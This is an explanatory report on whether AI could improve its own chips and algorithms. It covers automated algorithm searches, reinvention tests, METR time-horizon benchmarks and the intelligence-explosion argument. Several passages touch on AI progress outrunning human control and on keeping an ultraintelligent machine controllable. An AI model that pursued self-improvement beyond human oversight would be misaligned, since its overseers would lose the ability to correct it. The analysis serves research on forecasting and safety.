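# Could AI Invent or Improve the Hardware and Algorithms It Runs On, and Would That Bring a Singularity?

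## What AI is built on, and three claims about AI improving it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which is then better at building its own successor. The idea dates from the 1960s and was hypothetical for decades, but AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that develop them, so people can now observe part of the process. Some researchers expect it to become strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less, which is what "intelligence explosion" means here. Others expect the gains to run out. Much of the disagreement is about which part of AI is improving and whether that improvement helps bring about the next one.

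### The layers under an AI model

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Finding good values for the parameters and then using them to answer questions takes several layers of technology.

Chip factories are the bottom layer of what AI is built on. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Other companies usually design the chips. The best-known design is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia popularised the name in 1999 with a chip for video games, which draw a scene by doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, need the same kind of arithmetic. Google later designed a chip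 specifically for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and has used it in its data centres since 2015.

A chip's most heavily used instructions come in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. Matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third, accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model. Nineteenth-century mathematicians defined the operation, and programmers at Nvidia and elsewhere write the kernels for it. Their decisions, such as which numbers to hold in the chip's small, fast memory and for how long, affect how quickly a kernel runs but not the answer it gives.

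A model's architecture specifies which operations it performs and in what order. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer architecture in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the model use the other words in a passage to interpret each word. All current frontier models use the transformer, according to *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

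An untrained transformer produces gibberish because its parameters start out random. Training usually relies on some form of gradient descent. The model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it. The program makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch of data. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the method in 1847 as a way of solving equations. The training data are mostly web pages, books and computer code, which millions of people wrote with no thought of training an AI. Developers now also add a lot of text that other models have generated.

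People, rather than AI systems, came up with all the chips and methods named above.

### Optimising, inventing and compounding

"AI is improving AI" can mean that an AI optimises an existing part to do the same job with less time, energy or money. It can also mean that an AI invents a new part or principle. Or it can mean that the gains compound, because each one makes the AI better at finding more. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

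Matrix multiplication shows the difference between optimising and inventing. A programmer who rearranges how data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units is optimising the operation. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen invented a new algorithm that multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, which disproved the assumption that the standard method was the best possible. Enough clever rearrangement may amount to a new method, but most cases are clearly one or the other.

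An AI can optimise its own foundations without the gains compounding, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a company needs 100 days to train a model, and matrix multiplication takes up 40 of them. Its current AI rewrites the kernel to run twice as fast, so the next model takes 80 days to train. The company gives the new model the same job, but the kernel now has little room for improvement. The new model saves two days, and the one after it saves half a day. Even a kernel that took no time at all would leave 60 days of other work. These are all real improvements made by an AI, but they get smaller each time. The first speed-up made the next model quicker to train but no better at programming. For the gains to compound, the company would have to use the saved time to make the next model better at finding improvements, and by enough to make up for the easy ones having already been found.

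Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", made a similar point in the 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*. His example was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When it optimises its own code, it speeds itself up once and then stops improving, much as an investor's money doesn't grow exponentially unless the interest is reinvested.

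Invention and compounding can also occur separately. An AI might invent a successor to the transformer and then find nothing else of the kind for ten years. A long series of small optimisations could compound if each one sped up the search for the next. Anthropic emphasises this kind of gradual improvement. It argues that ideas as large as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells AI that does such work, but the logical point that compounding does not require a major breakthrough at every step still holds.

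*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" for whether an improver, meaning whatever proposes the improvements to a system, has itself improved. A researcher gives the earlier and later versions of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. If the later version produces the better successor, the improver has improved. Showing that the gains compound requires repeated swap tests in which that advantage keeps growing. Without such a test, a better final system proves little about the improver, because an improver that never changes can still keep delivering better products. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 studies in their data that claimed a better improver, only 4 compared an earlier version with a later one from identical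 starting points at a matched budget.

### Good's argument and the two meanings of "Singularity"

The classic argument for compounding comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this passage, including the condition about docility.

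Good's definition assumes that the machine can both optimise and invent, so his argument depends on whether improvements compound, a step he argues only briefly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. That dispute needs its own section. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Good described a feedback process in technology, which a laboratory of people, AI agents and automatic tests could carry out.

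Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. He described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by the creation of intelligence greater than human. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Self-aware computers were one of four routes he described, along with computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human mind. Vinge traced the word back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term to a mass readership and predicted the event for 2045. Kurzweil reached that date by extending long-running exponential trends in computing, whereas Good had expected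 a sudden upswing. In popular usage, the singularity is the point at which technological change outruns human control or prediction.

In mathematics, a singularity is more exactly defined as a point where a quantity reaches infinity at a finite time. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any given date. But if the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, the times add up to two years, so infinitely many doublings fit inside them. No physical quantity can behave like this, so a model that predicts a singularity must fail before the date it gives, though it may still be right about the acceleration up to the point where it fails.

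Writers switch between these meanings, and some add their own. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) compares some thirty publications. Among them, William Nordhaus uses "Singularity" for economic growth above 20% a year, which is neither infinite nor necessarily beyond control. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the infinite case, which is stricter than this report's usage. The difference matters in practice because AI progress could become too fast for humans to control while every quantity stayed finite, and showing that infinite growth is impossible would not rule that out.

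### Three feedback loops and how to measure a gain

AI can contribute to its own improvement through several feedback loops, some much longer than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, code and data used to make AI, including kernels, architectures and training methods. In the chip design loop, AI does the research that Nvidia, TSMC and ASML now employ people to do, improving chip design and technology so that the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and factories, and in the full version they also mine and transport the raw materials.

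A loop's generation time is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helped to make. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though smaller adjustments to a finished model take much less. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and then fill data centres, and a new factory takes years. The software loop can therefore run fastest, and Forethought expects AI to take it over first because the work happens entirely on computers. The loops also support one another, since better chips give software researchers more computing power even when their own discoveries are becoming rarer.

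To compare a better kernel with a better chip, researchers generally measure both in compute, the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as having more compute. The imaginary company's first kernel is a multiplier of 1.25, because the same chips now do in 80 days what used to take 100. If the company also finds a training method that halves the calculation a model needs, the two gains multiply to 2.5. Effective compute is training compute times all the multipliers found so far. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes this as *A* × *C*, where *A* is the algorithmic multiplier and *C* is training compute. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations with a multiplier of 2.5 counts as 2.5 × 10²⁶.

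Real multipliers have been large. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress against GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They use its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is a modest target by now, and the same methods may speed up training by a larger or smaller factor in a model of today's size.

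Experiment compute is the share of a company's compute used to test research ideas, rather than to train models for release or serve them to users. The distinction matters because an AI that proposes ten times as many ideas does not provide ten times as many chips to test them.

### How much "self" is in self-improvement

In the made-up case, the kernel did not improve itself, and strictly speaking neither did the AI, because the company chose the kernel as the target and speed as the goal. Salvaggio (2026) presses this objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking what the "self" is. Salvaggio argues that something has to produce the signal that marks one version as better than another, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. At present, a model cannot supply equally good signals for every layer of its own design.

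Published research supports much of this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them partly by who validates an improvement. At one extreme, a person reviews every change; at the other, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall in between, with an automatic test scoring the changes and people auditing the outcome. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their classification takes the objective as given. It doesn't cover whether the test still measures the right thing. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in its own engineering, where people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

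Whether such work counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and definitions differ. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of its researchers observe that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for full autonomy. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, to mean an AI that designs and develops its own successor unaided. That definition is clear, but it excludes everything observed so far, including partial cases that might show whether the feedback is getting stronger.

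"Recursive self-improvement" here covers every degree of AI involvement, from an engineer who accepts one AI-written kernel to an AI that builds its successor alone. The term therefore does not indicate how strong the feedback is or how much of the work people still do.

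## Could an AI have invented today's algorithms? Automated search and reinvention tests

People invented the methods behind current AI, but that doesn't settle whether a machine could have. To investigate, researchers have had computers search for learning algorithms. More recently, they have run reinvention tests, in which they hide a known discovery from a language model and check whether the model can rediscover it.

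### What inventing an algorithm involves

To invent something, people have to produce an idea, recognise that it is better than the alternatives, and have the hardware and data to show it. Different people may do these things, sometimes decades apart.

Backpropagation makes gradient descent practical in a large neural network. It works backwards from the error in the network's output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each parameter contributed. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, without neural networks in mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation lets networks learn useful internal features. The most convincing demonstration came only in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers used two GPUs and more than a million labelled photographs.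 Neither GPUs nor such large sets of labelled photographs were available in 1970.

The transformer took much less time. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention as an addition to translation networks that read a sentence one word at a time. In 2017, the transformer's inventors dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention. No theorem showed that this would work better, so they found out by training the model on millions of translated sentences. The larger version took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs.

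Inventing such a change requires both the idea and enough chips to test it, and an AI might have only one of these. Testing a new kind of chip, as the GPU once was, also requires a factory to make it.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to get a computer to invent machine learning from basic mathematics. Their search space, the set of everything the search could find, consisted of short programs in three parts. One part sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one learns from the correct answer. Each line applies one of 65 operations, such as multiplying a number by a vector. They chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

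The search starts with a population of empty programs, usually between 100 and 1,000 on each processor. It picks ten at random, compares their scores and copies the best one. Then it mutates the copy by adding or removing a line, rewriting a whole part at random, or changing one of the inputs to a line. The mutated copy replaces the oldest program in the population, and the cycle repeats. To score a program, the search trains it on some examples and measures its error on others. Real and colleagues kept the examples tiny, so a single processor core could score 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

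The speed mattered because good programs are rare. Even for linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, only one in ten million randomly sampled programs was acceptable. Evolutionary search did better, and on a harder task it produced a two-layer neural network with working backpropagation code.

That is the project's best-known result, but the researchers had given the search a lot of help. They used another two-layer network to generate the answers the programs had to predict, so they knew a network would fit. They also allowed only the operations such a network needs and fixed the length of each part to match the known solution.

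A second experiment removed this help and used small photographs instead. In 13 of 20 runs, the search produced a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. The best program scored 84.1% in the final test, against 82.2% for the hand-designed network. It averaged its parameters over time and rescaled its gradients, two techniques people had already published. A third experiment showed that random mutation can reinvent a technique when it helps with the task. Real and colleagues started from a working network and shortened the training. All 30 runs then evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, a standard technique, compared with 3 of 30 runs when training was longer.

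The evolved programs were not suited to practical use because the search space could not express convolution or batch normalisation, which the best image models then relied on. The project was more useful as an influence on later searches, which started from something people had already built.

### Starting from the best human design

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a better transformer. Its building blocks were also basic operations, but the starting population was filled with copies of the transformer, because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down numerically within five minutes of training. The search scored about 25,000 candidates by how well each predicted text after a fixed amount of training. Early stopping cut the average to 1.1 chip-hours per candidate, so the whole search would have taken a single chip about three years.

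The winner, Primer, differed from the transformer in many ways, so the researchers removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Multiplying some internal values by −1.12 had no effect, and sharing parameters between two parts of attention generally made the model worse. Two simple changes accounted for most of the gain. The first was to square the output of the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second was to add a small convolution to the attention mechanism, which mixes information from neighbouring words. In a model with 500 million parameters, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute to match the quality of an existing transformer.

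Developers have adopted one part of this, squared ReLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) uses it because it is part of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 architecture. But when the researchers compared it with SwiGLU, which a person proposed in 2020, SwiGLU had a net advantage of 15–20%, the opposite of what So and colleagues had found in their own models. The result also depends on the type of model. In *Bug or Feature²* (2026), squared functions helped a small language model but reduced an image model's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

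Lion came from a similar search for an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started from AdamW, the standard optimiser. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses both to set the size of each change. Lion keeps only one average, *m*, which saves memory. For a parameter *w* with gradient *g*, it does the following at each step:

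- *c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*
- *w* ← *w* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λw*)
- *m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

The sign function keeps only whether *c* is positive or negative, so this part of the update moves every parameter up or down by the same amount, *η*. The *λw* term also pulls parameters towards zero.

People had supplied the training loop, the gradients (and so backpropagation), a list of 45 mathematical functions and AdamW itself. When Chen, Liang and colleagues tried 2 million random programs instead, the best was much worse than AdamW. The full search took about 3,000 chip-days. It scored each candidate on a model that trained in under 20 minutes, but the real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Many candidates kept improving on the small models while getting worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore retested the promising ones at increasing sizes, then simplified the winner, which had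 included an unnecessary step that took the arcsine of each gradient.

Lion reduced the compute needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and Google uses it to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Its advantage in language modelling was smaller, and Chen, Liang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Lion and AdamW on some large datasets. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the sign function can stop some models from settling on a solution. By 2026 Lion was one of the baselines for newer optimisers, and *OLion* (2026) beat it on language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

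People had already published optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient, but Lion's way of combining the sign with two different averaging rates was new. A separate evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also produced sign-based updates, so the result was probably not a fluke of one search.

### Learning the learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error from rewards. People normally write the rule that changes the agent after each experience. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*; project page *disco rl*) used a neural network as the rule instead. The network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing from it. Hundreds of agents use the rule in parallel, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they perform, then uses gradient descent to adjust the rule so that the next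 agents learn faster.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, and the rule gradually comes to use them. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards. DeepMind developed a first version of the rule on 57 Atari games, and it also worked in games that weren't used to develop it. Developing the rule on more varied environments made it stronger, and it outperformed many rules that people had designed.

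Chen, Liang and colleagues had criticised earlier learned optimisers for working on small tasks but failing on large ones. Oh and colleagues report that their rule also trains agents with far more parameters and data than were used to develop it, which partly answers the objection. But all the tests were in games, and people still provided the agents, the rewards and gradient descent. DeepMind has released the code and the finished rule, but the evidence of the rule's quality comes from DeepMind itself.

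### Hiding known algorithms from a language model

None of these searches drew on written knowledge of machine learning. Language models are trained on a great deal of it, which should make them a better source of ideas. But asking a model to invent the transformer doesn't show whether it could have done so independently, because it can reproduce the design from its training data.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) first tried to remove the models' memory of the algorithms through unlearning, which is extra training that suppresses a particular piece of knowledge. They chose 20 algorithms from the foundations of computer science, including Euclid's for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Dijkstra's for finding the shortest route through a network, and Strassen's for multiplying matrices.

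For each algorithm, they first trained the model on about 3,000 examples of claiming not to know it. The model then repeatedly answered questions about the algorithm, while a second AI model judged the answers and rewarded only those that were readable and revealed nothing about it. Examples from general mathematics and coding helped preserve the model's other abilities. They trained three small open models this way, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. After training, the models revealed nothing about the algorithm in 90–96% of answers to test questions.

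The models then had to solve programming problems for which the missing algorithm was the efficient solution. In one prompt, the researchers asked for a new way to find shortest paths and specified how fast it had to be. The models could run code and revise their answers for up to 20 rounds, and they made 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level. A time limit ruled out slower methods, and the researchers checked the successful programs by hand. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

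| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, no model recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms even once. A Chinese programming-contest site gives difficulty ratings for 18 of the related problems. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms in this group but none of the 6 harder ones. Strassen's algorithm was also among the 9 failures, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking had failed that task without hints even before unlearning, so its later failure is not evidence about its ability to invent.

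After a failed attempt, each model reviewed its own work and tried again. This review raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. But Qwen recovered ten algorithms in all three cases. Feedback helped it fix ideas it already had, but didn't lead it to the ones it was missing.

In a separate experiment, Zhao, Luo and colleagues left the models' memories intact and only stopped them from writing an algorithm's name. The average success rate across four models fell by 23 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on names to retrieve what they know. That's plausible, but the ban blocked word fragments, which for Dijkstra's algorithm included "Short", "Success" and several single letters. The same models also lost 6 points on average in an unrelated mathematics contest. The two larger models,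 with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did much better on the hard cases. They still solved the Strassen task in about 40% of attempts, while the smaller two almost never did.

### Is recovery an upper bound on invention?

Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent. Unlearning rarely removes everything, and whatever remains should help, so they expect a model that had never seen the algorithm to do no better. Some of their data support this, since the models forgot Dijkstra's algorithm least thoroughly and Gemma solved that task in 88% of attempts. The models also kept their knowledge of later computer science, some of which builds on the missing algorithm. The prompt told them that a fast solution existed, which the original inventors had to find out for themselves.

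But unlearning can also make a model worse at inventing than one that had never seen the algorithm. The judge withheld the reward whenever an answer correctly described the algorithm's central mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. The training therefore discouraged the reasoning that the test was meant to measure. Zhao, Luo and colleagues reply that they kept the programming tasks out of the training, and that the models did well with step-by-step hints. This shows that the models could still write the code, but not that they were as likely as before to think of the method. Unlearning also did wider damage, lowering Gemma's average score in the mathematics contest from 82% to 68%.

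Because some errors raise the recovery rates and others lower them, the rates are not a reliable upper bound even for these three models. They are even weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026, which did not go through unlearning. The study does show that small models rely heavily on memory when they appear to solve a classic problem.

Training a model only on text from before a discovery would be a cleaner test. Zhao, Luo and colleagues considered training a model without the 20 algorithms but judged it too expensive. For an old algorithm such as Dijkstra's, which dates from 1956, a cutoff date would also remove most of computer science. The transformer is a better candidate, because text up to early 2017 already covers attention, GPUs and modern programming.

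### Repeating a year of training improvements

Reproducing recent research is closer to what an AI would have to do to improve itself. Since 2024, hobbyists and researchers have competed to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. By May 2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 of their successive records into tasks. An AI agent receives the code for one record and has to match the speed of the next, though it doesn't have to use the same idea. If the human record cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets to nine, it has recovered half of the speed-up.

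In the version without hints, which is the one that resembles invention, agents based on four models from early 2025 recovered less than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With hints, the task is mainly to turn a description into working code, and the agents struggled with that too. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% when it had pseudocode (an outline of the change in simplified code) and 46% when it also had a description in words and a short mock research paper. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

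In another experiment, which bears on whether gains compound, Zhao, Magka and colleagues made the agent continue from its own code instead of giving it the human code at every stage. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the next and none of the one after that.

The low scores are more striking because the human records were public and the models may have seen some of them in training. But an agent had at most 20 hours per task, while the human competitors worked in parallel for months. The models are also nearly two years old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

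### Why mathematics has moved faster

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that AI agents can combine familiar ideas and explore the possibilities within a field, but can't yet transform the field so that new kinds of ideas become possible. They take these three categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden. They attribute the limit to the fact that the agents produce likely continuations of human text. For example, GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler cases, which they count as extrapolation.

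The argument leaves out selection. A model that usually produces conventional ideas can still make an unconventional discovery if it produces enough ideas and a reliable method selects the good ones. AutoML-Zero arrived at backpropagation by selecting among random edits.

Results from late 2026 also go far beyond one formula. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps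 some smaller part of that space into itself. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), the answer is no, and the proof constructs an operator that does not. A run of AI results in theoretical computer science also led the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson to write in November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would show that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

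By Boden's definition, finding the operator may still count as exploration, since people had already posed the question and defined the terms for answering it. The same is true of Strassen's algorithm, and the transformer was largely a new combination of known parts. If exploration and combination were enough to produce today's algorithms, an AI would not have needed to transform a field to invent them.

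Recognising which ideas were good would have been harder. Mathematics suits AI unusually well here, because a computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment, and a correct proof stays correct. OpenAI's model could fail on nine problems out of ten and still produce hundreds of results. The Xena Project (2026) found that about 45% of the papers included computer-checkable proof code.

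A new architecture or optimiser has no such proof, so researchers have to train a model with it to see whether it helps. The result can depend on the model's size, the data and how they measure the resources used. For Muon, an optimiser developed during the GPT-2 competition, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) measured a gain of about 10% over AdamW in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and 20–30% for a modified version. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons on equal amounts of data. When the researchers compared equal training times instead, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time.

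The computing time each test takes also limits how many ideas a search can try. AutoML-Zero could test thousands of programs a second because its tasks were tiny. Lion's search needed up to 20 minutes of chip time for each candidate and Primer's needed about an hour, even though both used models far smaller than the ones they were meant to improve. Some of the algorithms that AI runs on are much easier to judge. Algebra is enough to confirm that Strassen's method needs only seven multiplications, and a programmer can time a new kernel in seconds. Such easy checks suit automated systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

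The transformer falls somewhere in between. Its first test took less than four days on eight GPUs, an amount of computing power that an AI company could easily give an automated researcher today. But that test showed only that the transformer was better at translation. Its value for general-purpose AI became clear later, when developers trained much larger versions.

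## Controlled tests of AI agents doing AI research

Reinvention tests check whether an AI can repeat a discovery that people have already made. Other experiments give an AI agent a problem with no known best answer, such as making a training program run faster, and measure how much progress it makes. An agent is a language model that can run code, look at the results and try again without a person's approval.

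### Task, budget, score and human comparison

Most of these tests follow the same plan. The agent receives a program that works but isn't very good, a set number of chips and a deadline. It can change any part of the program, and a script scores the result, for example by timing it. Human experts do the same task under the same conditions, because a threefold speed-up is hard to judge without knowing whether a good engineer may achieve the same in an afternoon.

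METR's RE-Bench, an influential early test from November 2024, consisted of seven machine learning tasks, one of which was to write a fast kernel. The starting program scored 0 and a strong solution by METR scored 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time, though. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. One agent still wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did.

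Those agents used models from 2024, and METR has since had to look for much harder tasks. It combined RE-Bench with two sets of software tasks, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. METR (2026) expanded the collection in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the collection "nearly saturated", because the best models were solving so many of the tasks that their results hardly distinguished them.

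### A working week, and why the number is uncertain

METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps a running record. METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Then it runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve for the probability of success:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. The model may need only minutes for those tasks, and it can still fail some short ones.

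In January 2026, the record was roughly five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the estimate was so imprecise because the collection contained few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those would take humans, and the model solved most of the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that far too low.

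On November 20, METR published results from a new collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little under fourfold a year from 2019 through 2025.

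Measurement is harder partly because comparing agents with people becomes expensive. Timing one expert on a week-long task costs a week's pay, and a reliable average requires several experts. Most of the human times in the new collection are therefore estimates.

An outside reanalysis suggests that this affects the horizons more than the trend. METR's standard method treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one expert typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts also raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful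 times suggest.

An error shared by all the tasks shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task difficulty changes the doubling time. If METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the trend understates real progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The horizon also depends on choices made in fitting the curve. METR (2026) estimated in a research note that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon on the earlier collection by 10–15%.

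The new collection also includes tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR staff marked the designs. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, nevertheless reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. A design can narrowly pass without being worth running, so the marks are better evidence of improvement than of usefulness. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Because there are only a few such tasks, it is difficult to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

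The working-week figure therefore applies mainly to tasks whose results can be checked. These include much of the engineering in AI research, such as kernels and training programs, but not deciding which line of research to pursue.

### Unusual solutions that scored lower

An agent can get a high score by combining well-known tricks, so a score alone doesn't show whether it discovered anything. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) tried to measure novelty separately in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, using ten past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset.

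They define creativity as novelty combined with usefulness, and they take two kinds of novelty from Margaret Boden, whose categories Franceschelli and Musolesi also used. A solution has P-creativity if it is new compared with the agent's own earlier attempts. It has H-creativity if it is new compared with what people had tried. For each contest, the human record consisted of between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks, documents in which contestants share their code. Usefulness is how much of the distance from a placeholder entry to the best human score the solution covers:

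impact = (*S* − *S*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

*S* is the solution's score, *S*₀ the placeholder's and *S*₁ the top human's. An impact of 0.5 means that the agent got halfway.

GPT-5 rated the novelty of each solution from 0 to 4. Routine changes, such as adjusting the learning rate, scored 0. On 300 solutions that three trained people had also rated for P-creativity, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and theirs was 0.73. The agents being tested used either GPT-5 itself or Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Each run allowed eight hours and up to ten completed solutions.

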